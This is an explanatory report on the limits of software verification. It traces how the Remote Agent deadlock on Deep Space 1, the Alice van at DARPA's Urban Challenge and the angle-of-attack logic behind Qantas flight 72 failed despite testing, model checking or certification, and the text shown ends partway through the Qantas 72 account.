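# Why verified autonomous software has still failed in deployment

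## What it means to verify software

Software verification means showing that a program meets a written statement of what it must do. Engineers run tests, examine the code, search every state that a design can reach, or write a mathematical proof. They are most thorough with software that steers something by itself, such as a spacecraft or an airliner, but some of that software has still failed in service. Remote Agent, a program that NASA put in charge of its Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, hung in flight, although engineers had exhaustively searched part of its design for that kind of fault. The explanation for such failures nearly always lies in what the engineers checked, what statement they checked it against, and what they assumed about the world.

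### The form of a guarantee

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the software must or must not do. The *implementation* is the program itself, both the source code that people write and the machine code that a processor runs. A *model* is a simplified mathematical description of the software or its surroundings, and many checks run on the model instead of on what it describes. An *environment assumption* is a condition on hardware, surroundings or people that a guarantee depends on.

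The neatest account of how these fit together comes from a software engineer, Michael Jackson. A customer's requirement, as Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, points out, concerns the world and not the computer. Whoever orders a lift controller wants the car to come when called. The computer cannot touch the car. It can switch a motor and read some sensors, and facts about the lift have to bridge the rest of the distance. Write R for the requirement, E for the facts about the environment and S for the specification of the machine. Then the engineer has to show that

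E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows by logic from E and S, with no further knowledge of the world.

In Jackson's lift, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears until the car coasts 12 inches, the program still meets S, but the car stops nearly four inches above the floor and passengers trip on the step. E is then false, because it says the car coasts 8 inches. No programmer could have made it true, since E describes what the world does regardless of the machine. E also has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, which Jackson warns is notoriously hard to predict for traffic and human habits.

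Verification thus shows that a property holds if the environment assumptions are true and the model is faithful to the real software and its surroundings. The proof does not establish that either condition is met. A system with a sound proof can therefore violate the proved property, but only if at least one of these conditions is false. It can also do harm without violating the property, if the property was the wrong one to prove.

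### Four ways to check a program

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the specification requires. It is the only method that exercises the real machine code on real hardware, including any faults the compiler introduced. Its weakness is that the possible inputs can be too numerous to try. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) contains an exercise on how long it would take, at 100 tests a second, to try every combination of inputs to one logical expression with 36 true-or-false inputs. There are 2^36 combinations, about 69 billion, so the answer is nearly 22 years. Critical airborne software from 1995 contained expressions with more than 36 conditions. Testers therefore have to choose a tiny sample, and a fault can go undetected until someone happens to use an untested input that triggers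 it.

Model checking replaces sampling with an exhaustive search, but it searches a model of the system, not the system itself. The engineer describes the system as a finite graph of states and writes the property in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always or eventually. For instance, "G ¬bad" means "at every moment, nothing bad". The tool then explores the graph. If the property fails, most tools print a counterexample, the exact sequence of steps that leads to the violation. Some people use model checkers for that feature alone, according to *Model Checking* (2009), the lecture Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis gave on receiving the Turing Award for the technique.

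The main obstacle to model checking is state explosion. A system of n processes with m states each can have m^n states, so ten processes with ten states each can have ten billion, while simple enumeration can handle about a million. Compact ways of representing large sets of states have raised that limit enormously. The other standard remedy is abstraction, in which someone decides which details are inessential and leaves them out of the model. Model checking is very good at finding rare orderings of events that no tester would think of, but it cannot find a behaviour that the abstraction removed or a violation of a property that nobody wrote down.

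Deductive proof can cover infinitely many states because it does not enumerate them. The engineer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, then proves that the code leads from the first condition to the second. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) reports that Airbus has used this method in production since 2002 in place of some tests of individual functions. Each proof covers only one function, so the proofs miss bugs in which one function calls another under a mistaken assumption about what the other does. Airbus was working on proofs of larger groups of functions for that reason.

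For larger proofs, people use a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle in which they write a proof and the computer checks each step. A prominent example is the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that did the work, states the theorem that the kernel's code does what its abstract specification describes "and nothing more". If the proof's assumptions hold, this rules out buffer overflows, memory leaks and several other common operating-system errors. The page also warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

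seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel's proof. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel are correct. It also assumes that the hardware works as described and that devices able to write straight into memory do not overwrite the kernel. The *verification boundary* is the line between what a proof covers and what it leaves unproved. A proof's *trusted base* is the compiler, runtime, hardware and proof checker, all of which must work for the proof to mean anything. The seL4 team has shrunk that base a good deal. On some processors, an automatic tool checks the machine code against the source code, so nobody needs to trust the compiler. The team worries little about the proof checker, since computers are good at checking proofs, and says that anyone anxious about the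 proof should worry about its assumptions instead.

Static analysis examines program code without running it. Some tools only look for suspicious patterns, but a *sound* analyser can prove that a whole class of errors is absent. It does this by deliberately overestimating what the program might do. If the estimate puts a variable between 1 and 50, dividing by that variable is safe. If the estimate runs from −3 to 50, the tool raises an alarm, even if the variable never reaches zero when the program runs. Souyris and colleagues report that Astrée, an analyser its makers tuned to aircraft control programs, handles 500,000 lines of such code with almost no false alarms. Astrée can prove that no array index runs out of bounds and no number overflows, but these proofs don't show that the numbers are right for the aircraft.

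### How regulators certify aircraft software

Formal methods remain the exception in the aerospace industry. *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012), a survey of the field, found that engineers still did most of their checking through simulation and testing, and that verification and validation together took up more than half the cost of developing critical software. An airliner's software must have certification, which in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants only for a complete aircraft or engine, because regulators have learned from experience that many hazards come from interactions between supposedly separate systems.

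DO-178B, a guideline that an industry body issued in 1992, shaped most of the software now used in aircraft. It assigns each piece of software a design assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The table combines the account in Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) with the test criteria that Hayhurst and colleagues list.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives to meet | Strictest code coverage required |
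|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous or severe-major | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | Decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | Statement |
| D | Minor | – | 28 | None |
| E | No effect | – | None | None |

Rushby repeats a simple derivation of the one-in-a-billion figure. Suppose 100 aircraft of a type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, a total of about ten million hours, and each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a failure rate of at most roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour.

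The objectives cover plans, reviews, documents and the tracing of every requirement to code and tests. The tests have to come from the requirements. Engineers who wrote tests from the code would tend to accept whatever it does as correct, and their tests could not reveal a requirement that nobody had implemented. Engineers run the requirements-based tests first, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised.

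A small decision, such as "sound the alarm if A or B", shows how the coverage measures differ. Statement coverage requires every line to run at least once. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out true at least once and false at least once. Two tests achieve this, one with A true and B false and the other with both false, but both would still pass if the programmer had forgotten B. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Adding a third test, with A false and B true, meets this requirement and would reveal that B was missing. A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 such tests, so the 36-input decision needs about 37 tests instead of the 69 billion needed to try every combination.

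Rushby thinks MC/DC serves two further purposes that the guideline doesn't state. It forces the requirements to be nearly as detailed as the code, because the tests come from the requirements but must reach every branch of the code. It also exposes code that no requirement called for, because no requirements-based test can reach it.

DO-178C succeeded DO-178B at the end of 2011, keeping its core and adding supplements, including one on formal methods. A developer can now earn certification credit with formal analysis if the model represents the software conservatively and the method is sound, meaning that it may raise false alarms but will not miss an error. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance and lets companies with established DO-178B processes keep using them under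 certain conditions. One certified aircraft may therefore contain both software with machine-checked proofs and software with none, and the certificate does not show which software has proofs.

### Correctness and perfection

The tolerated rates in the table above limit how often software may fail in flight, but the objectives all concern whether it is correct, and a higher level mostly means more objectives. To explain why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour, Rushby draws a distinction that much of what follows depends on.

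Hayhurst and colleagues sum up verification in the question "are we building the system right?" Validation checks whether it is the right system, meaning whether the specification suits the purpose. Software is *correct* if it meets its requirements. Rushby calls software *perfect* if it never suffers a safety failure however long it runs, judged against the requirements that somebody should have written. In his example, software that pumps fuel between an aircraft's tanks is correct if it pumps exactly as the software requirements specify. It is perfect if the engines always get fuel and the weight never shifts in a way that the aircraft's structure or balance cannot bear. Accident investigators apply the standard of perfection, and Rushby assigns a probability to meeting it.

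A *specification gap* is a difference between what a specification says and what safety requires. Rushby concludes from incident reports, supported by anecdote, that these gaps account for essentially all failures of flight software, and programming errors for none. The evidence is incomplete because manufacturers don't share their internal data, so outsiders learn only of faults that caused an incident. But the pattern is what one would expect, because a test derived from a wrong requirement is wrong in the same way, and the software passes it.

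Proving software perfect would require the right requirements to prove it against, and no document is guaranteed to contain them. Jackson gives a reason to think this will not change. Engineers have built computers so carefully that the programming manual reliably describes what the machine does, but nobody has built the physical world that way, and any general statement about it may have unlimited exceptions. Formal tools can help engineers get the requirements right. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, has found it worthwhile to run a model checker on software requirements to see whether they satisfy known safety properties before anyone writes code, although someone still has to think of those properties.

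### A level crossing

In an invented example, a road crosses a single railway track on which trains run one way. One sensor lies a kilometre up the line and another just beyond the road. A controller sets a "train detected" flag when a train passes the first sensor and clears it when a train passes the second. The engineers want to prove that the controller never raises the barrier while a train is between the sensors. In their model, a train is between the sensors or not, the flag is set or clear, and the barrier is up or down, which makes eight combinations. A model checker examines every reachable combination and finds no violation. The engineers then prove that the source code follows the model. They also write down their environment assumption, which is that each sensor fires whenever a train passes it.

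The first accident comes from the requirement. The property restricts *raising* the barrier but not lowering it, so a controller that left the barrier up forever would satisfy it. The real controller waits 30 seconds after the first sensor fires before it lowers the barrier. Somebody chose that delay with freight trains in mind, to spare drivers a long wait. A freight train at 20 metres a second takes 50 seconds to reach the road, but an express at 40 metres a second takes 25, so it arrives while the barrier is still up and cars are crossing. The model has no clock, and the proved property held throughout. More proof of the same property would not have helped, but talking to the people who write the timetable might have.

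Next, the sensor up the line breaks. A train passes it, the flag stays clear, and the barrier stays up. If an earlier train has only just left, the controller may raise the barrier as the new one approaches. Here the environment assumption was false. Because the engineers had written it down, a maintenance team could have known that lives depended on that sensor, or a designer could have fitted a second one.

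Then the railway lays a second track and wires its sensors to the same two inputs. Train one passes its first sensor, and the controller sets the flag. Train two passes the first sensor on the other track, which changes nothing because the flag is already set. When train one leaves the crossing, the controller clears the flag and raises the barrier while train two is still approaching. The checker's search was exhaustive, but its model contained only one train. With two trains in the model, the checker would have printed this sequence as a counterexample.

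Finally, the compiler can introduce a fault when it turns the source code into machine code. Suppose a faulty optimisation removes the instruction that tests the flag before the barrier goes up. The proof covered the source code, which is still correct. Souyris and colleagues describe two defences: a compiler that its developers have proved correct once and for all, or a separate tool that checks each compiled program against its source. Ordinary testing of the finished controller would probably expose this fault too, which is one good reason to keep testing software that has a proof.

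### Three labels for the cases

People use the word "verified" for very different amounts of checking, which alone can confuse an argument about whether proof works. This report therefore uses three labels. Software is *proved* if someone has proved stated properties of the software itself. It is *partly checked* if the formal analysis covered only some of its parts, or only a model of them. It is *certified* if a regulator or a comparable authority approved it based mainly on reviews and tests. The level-crossing controller is proved, but it would be only partly checked if the engineers had stopped after the model checker and never connected the model to the code. Remote Agent was partly checked, and most airliner software is certified.

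Whether software was certified, partly checked or proved affects what we can conclude from a crash. If certified software fails because of a programming error, an advocate of proof can fairly reply that a proof would have caught it. If partly checked software fails, investigators first need to find out whether the fault was in the part that the engineers analysed. Only a failure of proved software directly shows what a proof does not cover, and few of the famous failures are of that kind.

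## Parts left out of the check and the Deep Space 1 deadlock

A team at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a model checker on one part of Remote Agent in 1997, two years before it flew, so the software counts as "partly checked". The fault that stopped it in space was in another part, which nobody had written yet in 1997, and was nearly identical to one the team had found. People therefore cite the case to argue both that formal verification works and that it doesn't.

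### Three programs in charge of a probe

Ground controllers usually send a spacecraft long lists of timed commands. Ames and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built Remote Agent to take goals instead and work out the commands on board. Its trial took place on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes only two goals for the trial, which were to spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Three programs turned these goals into commands.

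The planner drew up a schedule using a model of the spacecraft that contained rules such as "the ion engine may thrust only while the craft holds a fixed direction" and "thrusting takes 2,416 watts". Determining the orbit required photographs of asteroids, so the planner added the photographs and the turns needed to point the camera, and searched for an arrangement that broke no rule. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

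The executive carried out the plan. It split each task into smaller steps and then single commands, ran many tasks at once, and kept checking that the conditions each task needed still held. Livingstone, the diagnosis program, compared the commands with the sensor readings they should produce. If the executive switched on the camera and no current flowed, Livingstone inferred which component had most likely failed and proposed a repair, such as resetting a device or repeating the command. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new one.

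Ground controllers or the probe's ordinary flight software could switch off the whole agent with one command. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, this tight control did much to persuade Deep Space 1's managers to let the agent fly.

### The analysis of 1997

The executive's many tasks shared one processor, and a scheduler switched between them. This arrangement can cause a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which tasks run, or a *deadlock*, in which tasks wait for each other and none can continue. A race condition can lead to a deadlock, and may do so only once in thousands of runs.

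*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the Ames team examined the executive's core services in April and May 1997 with SPIN, a model checker for concurrent programs. SPIN accepts models only in its own language, Promela, and the executive was written in Lisp, so the team translated about 3,000 lines of Lisp by hand into 500 lines of Promela. They kept the operations on one data structure, the lock table, and left out most other details. They also limited the number of tasks in the model to keep SPIN's search small.

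The lock table prevents conflicts between tasks that use the same equipment. One task may need the camera on while another needs it off, so a task has to lock the condition it needs before bringing it about. A separate database records which conditions actually hold on the spacecraft. If a locked condition stops holding, the table and the database no longer match, and a background task called the daemon is supposed to detect this and interrupt every task that depends on the condition.

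The team checked two properties. The *release property* was that a task releases all its locks before it terminates. They wrote it as an assertion at the end of each task. The *abort property* was that if the database and a lock disagree, every task relying on that lock terminates. In temporal logic it reads

G (property broken → F tasks informed)

where G is "always", as before, and F means "at that moment or some later one".

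SPIN found five errors. One violated the release property. The programmers had taken care that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but had not protected the releasing step itself. If the daemon interrupted a task during that step, the task ended with the lock still in place. Three errors violated the abort property, and the fifth only made some code run twice.

One of the three abort errors was in the daemon. After checking the lock table, the daemon read counters that go up by one whenever the table or the database changes. If the counters had not changed since its last round, it slept until the next change. SPIN found a sequence in which a change arrived after the daemon had read the counters but before it went to sleep. The daemon missed the new count, and the wake-up signal had no effect because the daemon was still awake. It then went to sleep with an inconsistency in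 the table. Havelund and colleagues suggested that the daemon check the counters and go to sleep in a single uninterruptible step.

The searches covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. Building the model took about twelve person-weeks, and the verification took another week. The Remote Agent programmers thought they probably would not have found the errors any other way.

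Every error the team found in the model was also in the Lisp code, but nobody had shown that every error in the Lisp would appear in the model. The team acknowledged that simplifying the code for the model might have removed some errors. They had therefore not proved that the executive was free of race conditions, even in the code they studied.

### The deadlock of May 1999

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999, and a telemetry packet confirmed the start at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. At about seven the next morning, the flight team realised that the agent had not shut down the ion engine when it should have. The probe was healthy, and telemetry indicated that most of the agent was too, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The team learned what they could through the executive's low-level command interface, then ended the run. The agent had met about 70% of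 its objectives.

By late afternoon the team had the cause. Two of the executive's tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. Havelund and colleagues later published the faulty loop, with the names changed. In plain words, it amounts to this:

```
repeat forever:
    if stored count = counter of event 1:
        wait for event 1
    stored count := counter of event 1
    signal event 2
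```

Task A runs this loop, and its partner, task B, signals event 1 and waits for event 2. A signal wakes only a task that is already waiting, so if B signals while A is busy, the signal is lost. To handle this, the counter goes up with every signal, and A skips the wait if the counter differs from its stored count. The programmer had thus foreseen that signals might arrive when A wasn't waiting, and had covered every moment except the gap between the test and the wait.

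The table shows what happens if the scheduler switches tasks in that gap. The counter values are only for illustration.

| Step | Task A | Task B | A's stored count | Counter of event 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the numbers and finds no new event | Ready to run | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Not running | Signals event 1, but no task is waiting for it | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | Not running | Finds no new event 2 and starts waiting for it | 4 | 5 |
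| 4 | Resumes where it left off and starts waiting for event 1 | Waiting | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | Waiting for event 1, which only B signals | Waiting for event 2, which only A signals | 4 | 5 |

At step 4 the counter is already 5, and a second comparison would have prevented A from waiting. But A has finished its comparison, and its next instruction is to wait.

The remedy is to put the test and the start of the wait inside a *critical section*, a stretch of code during which the scheduler may not switch to another task. B can then signal event 1 only before the test or after A has begun to wait. If B signals before the test, A compares 4 with 5 and skips the wait. If B signals afterwards, the signal wakes A. In both cases A goes on to signal event 2, and B can continue. The scheduler has to be free to switch again once A is asleep, or B would never run.

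### Why testing missed it

Engineers had put the agent through more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed without seeing the deadlock. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes the computer scientist Nicola Muscettola as saying that the team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth and the bug never appeared. Even if all 3,000 runs had been independent and had matched flight conditions, the absence of a deadlock would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of one was below about one in a thousand per run. The runs also did not match flight conditions exactly. Testers cannot control the timing of task switches, which depends on whatever else the processor is doing. SPIN, by contrast, checks every possible switching point in its model, however unlikely.

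Remote Agent consisted of general-purpose engines, such as the planner's search program, and models describing Deep Space 1. Bernard and colleagues say that they focused their formal testing on the models and that the engines were tested as a side effect. This was a reasonable way to save effort on older engine code, which had run for years with many different models, but the deadlock was in newer engine code.

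The planner's testers had a related problem. Their test cases covered every pair of parameter values but missed a difficulty that arose only from a particular combination of three. They had also assumed that the spacecraft would never take more than 20 minutes to turn, when some turns took over an hour. With little time left, they used their knowledge of the planner to pick out 25 moments in the two-day scenario when the shape of a plan would change. They ran 88 tests at or between those moments, instead of trying all 172,800 possible times for replanning, and found two more bugs. The testers could use this approach because they chose when to start the planner, but they could not choose when the scheduler would switch tasks.

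### The patch that stayed on Earth

The Remote Agent team quickly wrote a patch. They also designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives, and tested it with the patch overnight, in about ten hours. On Wednesday the Deep Space 1 managers approved the scenario but refused to send the patch. Nayak and colleagues report that the managers refused because the patch had not been tested enough to give them confidence in it, and because experience on the ground testbeds suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. The team prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if the deadlock did recur.

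This had become normal practice in the months before the flight. Since January a board had reviewed every proposed change to Remote Agent, because any fix would alter a system that had already been tested. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the scenario so that the bug would not matter.

The managers' estimate had a weakness, since it relied on the same ground runs that had failed to reveal Tuesday's deadlock. Their decision not to patch the software still looks sensible, because they understood the fault, they had a way to continue if it came back, and the run was short. A bad patch could have done something nobody had prepared for. A model checker might have helped, because it could have tried every ordering of the repaired loop in seconds. A clean result would have been good evidence that the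 patch fixed the deadlock, but it would not have shown how the patch affected the rest of the agent.

The six-hour run took place on Friday 21 May, and the deadlock did not recur. However, a message confirming a change in the ion engine's state was lost somewhere between the flight software and the agent, so the agent stopped its start-up sequence for the engine. The team had known that lost messages could cause such faults, but had judged a remedy, resending the values at regular intervals, to be outside the scope of the experiment. The fault was harmless, and Remote Agent went on to complete 100% of its objectives.

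### A weekend with the source code

The Ames verification group heard about the deadlock on the Tuesday and offered to help. On Friday morning the Remote Agent team gave the group the executive's source code, without saying where the fault was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group gave themselves until Monday, when the flight team would be back. They called the exercise a "clean room" experiment because they had no contact with the people who had already found the bug.

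The team split into two groups. The first read the code and had picked out about 700 suspicious lines by Saturday afternoon. They passed these to the second group without revealing what they suspected. By Sunday morning the second group had a small model in Java. They ran it through Java PathFinder, a translator from Java to Promela that the Ames group had written after 1997 because translating by hand had taken so long. SPIN then found the same deadlock that had occurred in flight. Remote Agent was written in Lisp, so someone had to rewrite the suspicious code in Java by hand, but this took only about two hours once the team had narrowed it down.

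The weekend was less of a blind test than the name suggests, because the group had heard that the failure involved a "handshaking" exchange between two processes. More importantly, people in both groups recognised the pattern from the daemon of 1997, which Havelund and colleagues say greatly helped to narrow the search. The experiment therefore shows that someone who already suspects a particular fault can use a model checker to find out very quickly whether they are right. It does not show that a model checker run on the whole executive would have found the deadlock in two days.

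### Whether "verified software failed"

The best source for the claim that it did is Ron Garret, who designed the special language in which the executive's tasks were written. In *LISP in Space*, an interview on the CoRecursive podcast, Garret recalls that the software failed despite a formal proof of correctness and extensive ground testing. He says the proof assumed that programmers would use only the constructs of the special language, which ruled out deadlocks. A programmer who could not get the behaviour he needed from those constructs called a lower-level Lisp function instead. Nobody had made it clear to him that he mustn't, and Garret takes the blame for that.

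Garret was speaking decades later and got some details wrong. He remembers the team waking the stuck agent with an artificial event and continuing the same scenario, whereas the reports from 1999 and 2000 describe a halt and a new scenario three days later. His "formal proof" also sounds stronger than the analysis the Ames team described. Havelund, Lowry and Penix (2001), in *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*, did study the module whose bottom layer was Garret's language, but the 1997 work was a search of a simplified model, and it found violations.

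Garret's account of the programmer's shortcut is more plausible. The published fragment of the faulty loop refers to the counter as `esl::event-count`. ESL was Garret's language, and in Lisp a double colon is the usual way to reach a name that a package has not made public. That fits a programmer bypassing the language's official constructs, though it is not conclusive. If he is right, the guarantee depended on an assumption about how people would write code, and no tool or review enforced that assumption.

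All the accounts agree that the deadlock was in code that the analysis did not cover. Havelund and colleagues say they did not extend their first effort to the rest of the executive because that effort was meant to evaluate the technology, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, and they had neither the mandate nor the resources for more. They also say the faulty code was written after they had finished. Remote Agent's formal flight qualification relied on conventional testing. It is therefore wrong to describe this case as a failure of verified software, because the feasibility study covered only part of the executive and the deadlock was in a part written later.

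SPIN had found the same mistake two years earlier, but in a different place, the daemon. *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, a set of slides by Pecheur of the Ames group, gives verification too much credit in claiming that it "found it... two years ago!" SPIN could not have found the later bug then, because nobody had written the code that contained it, and finding the daemon's fault did not stop a programmer from making the mistake again.

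The faulty loop was simple enough for SPIN to find the deadlock as soon as someone gave it a model of that loop, so the method was adequate but had not been applied to the part that failed. A sceptic might also object that this excuse will always be available, since every check leaves something out. The objection has some force, because the probe's operators needed the whole agent to work, including the parts left out of the check. But the excuse can be tested, as it was here, by modelling the omitted part and seeing whether the method finds the fault. The objection would be stronger if the analysts had modelled the loop in 1997 and missed the fault.

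Model checking found a type of error that hundreds of hours of testing had missed, and found it early enough for the programmers to act. But it produced a list of five errors in particular lines of code. No one was required to check new code for the same errors, and repeating the analysis would have taken more weeks of translation by hand. The team could have applied the finding to new code with less work by putting the test, the wait and the critical section into a single construct, and having a tool reject any code that waited in another way. The programmer under pressure would then at least have had to ask for an exception.

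Bernard and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the flight. They recommended formal methods for the engines in particular, because an engine stays the same from one mission to the next and several missions can share the cost of checking it. This argument holds as long as the engine stays the same, but once somebody adds a loop to it, the earlier check no longer covers all of it.

### Alice at the intersection

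A self-driving van called Alice had not been proved correct, partly checked or certified when it failed in 2007 at the qualifying event of the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Its builders at Caltech and their partners had tested it by driving it more than 300 miles and simulating it for thousands of hours. People sometimes mention Alice alongside Remote Agent because it nearly caused a collision and there is a published proof about its controller, but that proof came two years after the failure and was prompted by it.

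Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) describe a Ford van with 25 processors and 48 separate programs. The team tested each component by itself, against assumptions about the other components that sounded reasonable but that nobody had stated precisely. Three of the components turned out to work badly together:

- The path planner drew the route that the van should follow over the next few metres.
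- The steering interface limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the hardware.
- The obstacle-avoidance system braked hard if the van came too close to something or strayed too far from its path.

Alice completed two of its three tasks. The third required it to turn left and merge into traffic. Starting from a low speed, the van could not steer sharply enough to follow the planned turn, so it drifted off the path. The obstacle-avoidance system detected the drift and braked. The planner then drew a new path from the van's position with an even sharper turn, which the slow van was even less able to follow. Alice stopped and started in the middle of a busy intersection, nearly crashed, and was out of the competition.

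Each of the three responses makes sense on its own. The tests left out the loop these responses formed, and testing the components one at a time would not have exposed it. Remote Agent's deadlock also needed two tasks to interact, but a model of a few dozen lines was enough to reproduce it. Reproducing Alice's fault would have required modeling the van's motion along with the software.

Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues did this afterwards in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*. Their model combined the controller's discrete steps with differential equations for the van's position, heading and speed. They then looked for an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that contains the starting state and that the system can never leave. For the continuous motion, they could show this without solving the equations, by checking that the motion points back inside at every point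 on the set's edge. They used a series of such sets, each inside the last, to prove that the van stays within a fixed distance of its path and that its errors in position and heading shrink as it drives along a long segment, which leaves it some margin for the next sharp turn.

The proof applies to a corrected model and holds only if the brakes do not come on too often, the turns are not too sharp for the length of the path, and the controller updates quickly enough for the van's top speed. The analysis quantified each of these limits in terms of the van's parameters. At the intersection in 2007, the planner was producing ever sharper turns and the brakes kept coming on. If the team had written down such limits before the contest, the people working on the planner and the brakes could have tested against them.

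## Wrong requirements in aircraft control software

The deadlock on Deep Space 1 was in code that nobody had analysed, but the fault that threw passengers against the ceiling of an Airbus A330 in October 2008 was in the software's specification. The software had been through reviews, simulations and flight tests, and it did what the specification required, so checking more of the code against the specification would have found nothing wrong.

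This kind of specification gap can arise at several stages. Engineers first work out what the whole aircraft must never do, then derive requirements for each system and detailed requirements for its software, and programmers write code to match. The code can follow the software requirements exactly even if an earlier step lost something. Rushby suspects the step from system requirements to software requirements. Engineers are still considering what could hurt someone before that step, but the DO-178B objectives that apply after it concern only whether the software is correct.

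### How much the incident reports can support

Rushby found that improper requirements caused essentially all known failures of flight software and that programming errors caused none, but the public evidence for this is limited. His paper cites official reports on one accident, Qantas flight 72, and three incidents, and points to a longer list that others compiled. The incidents involved a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London that year, and a Boeing 747 whose leading-edge slats retracted during take-off in 2009 after spurious signals from the thrust reversers. Rushby wrote that nobody had yet attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error.

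The sample is also selective, because it leaves out programming errors that testers caught or that did no harm. Rushby thinks DO-178B is effective at eliminating implementation faults, though at great cost. His finding therefore concerns the faults that remain after certification, and is little guide to how often programmers make mistakes.

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on Qantas 72, similarly describes widespread agreement that software problems in accidents usually come from flawed requirements, and that in aerospace these flaws are mostly omissions, such as an interaction between systems or a condition that the software cannot handle. This pattern is plausible, but the report also says that nobody had systematically evaluated how far software design problems contribute to flight-control incidents.

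### Three air-data units and a rule for combining them

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The A330's flight control computers are designed to push the nose down before that happens, and while they do, the pilot's sidestick has no effect on pitch. A falsely high reading is therefore dangerous, because it can make the computers push the nose down when the wing isn't close to stalling.

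The aircraft has three air data inertial reference units, each with its own angle-of-attack sensor. Three primary flight control computers read all three units 25 times a second. For most quantities the computers use the median of the three values, so a single wild reading cannot affect the result. For angle of attack, Airbus instead used the average of units 1 and 2, because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage while sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two sensors on the right can be wrong in the same way, making the median wrong too.

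An average offers no protection against a wild reading, so the computers had three safeguards:

- A rate limit restricted how quickly the value in use could change.
- If unit 1 or unit 2 differed from the median of all three by more than a set threshold, the computers ignored the current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If any unit stayed beyond its threshold for more than one second, the computers rejected its air data for the rest of the flight.

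After the 1.2 seconds, the computers took the average of the values from units 1 and 2 at that instant. They did not rate-limit this one sample or compare it with the median. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could rely on an old value during a dynamic manoeuvre, so the rule required a new value before a second hold could begin.

This worked for nearly every conceivable fault. If a unit jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, the computers rejected it after one second, before the hold ended. A single short spike was over before the hold ended, and further spikes during the hold had no effect. But if one spike started the hold and ended within a second, and another was present exactly when the hold ended, the computers accepted the second spike as genuine.

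Airbus had added the hold to fix an earlier problem, but the redesigned rule created a new one. The A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, first used the rule from the smaller A320, which had no hold. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected sensor 1, the only correct one.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers and 12 crew. At 12:40:26 local time, its air data inertial reference unit 1 began to send false values. The unit was probably mislabelling data, so that a message labelled "angle of attack" contained the value of some other quantity. Investigators never found the cause. One possibility was a high-energy particle striking a chip, which was suspected again after the A320 upset of 2025. The unit marked its inertial data as invalid but sent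 the false air data as valid.

The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the crew began to get false stall and overspeed warnings. For two minutes the computers filtered out the spikes in the angle-of-attack data. At 12:42:27, two spikes occurred 1.2 seconds apart. The table is based on a simulation in which Airbus reproduced the recorded movement of the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down.

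| Time since first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value in use | What the computers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averaged units 1 and 2 |
| 0 s | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | Started the 1.2-second hold |
| Under 1 s | Normal again | 2.3° | 2.3° | Continued the hold, with no reason to reject unit 1 |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | Ended the hold, averaged the current readings and commanded nose down |
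| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | Kept the nose-down command |
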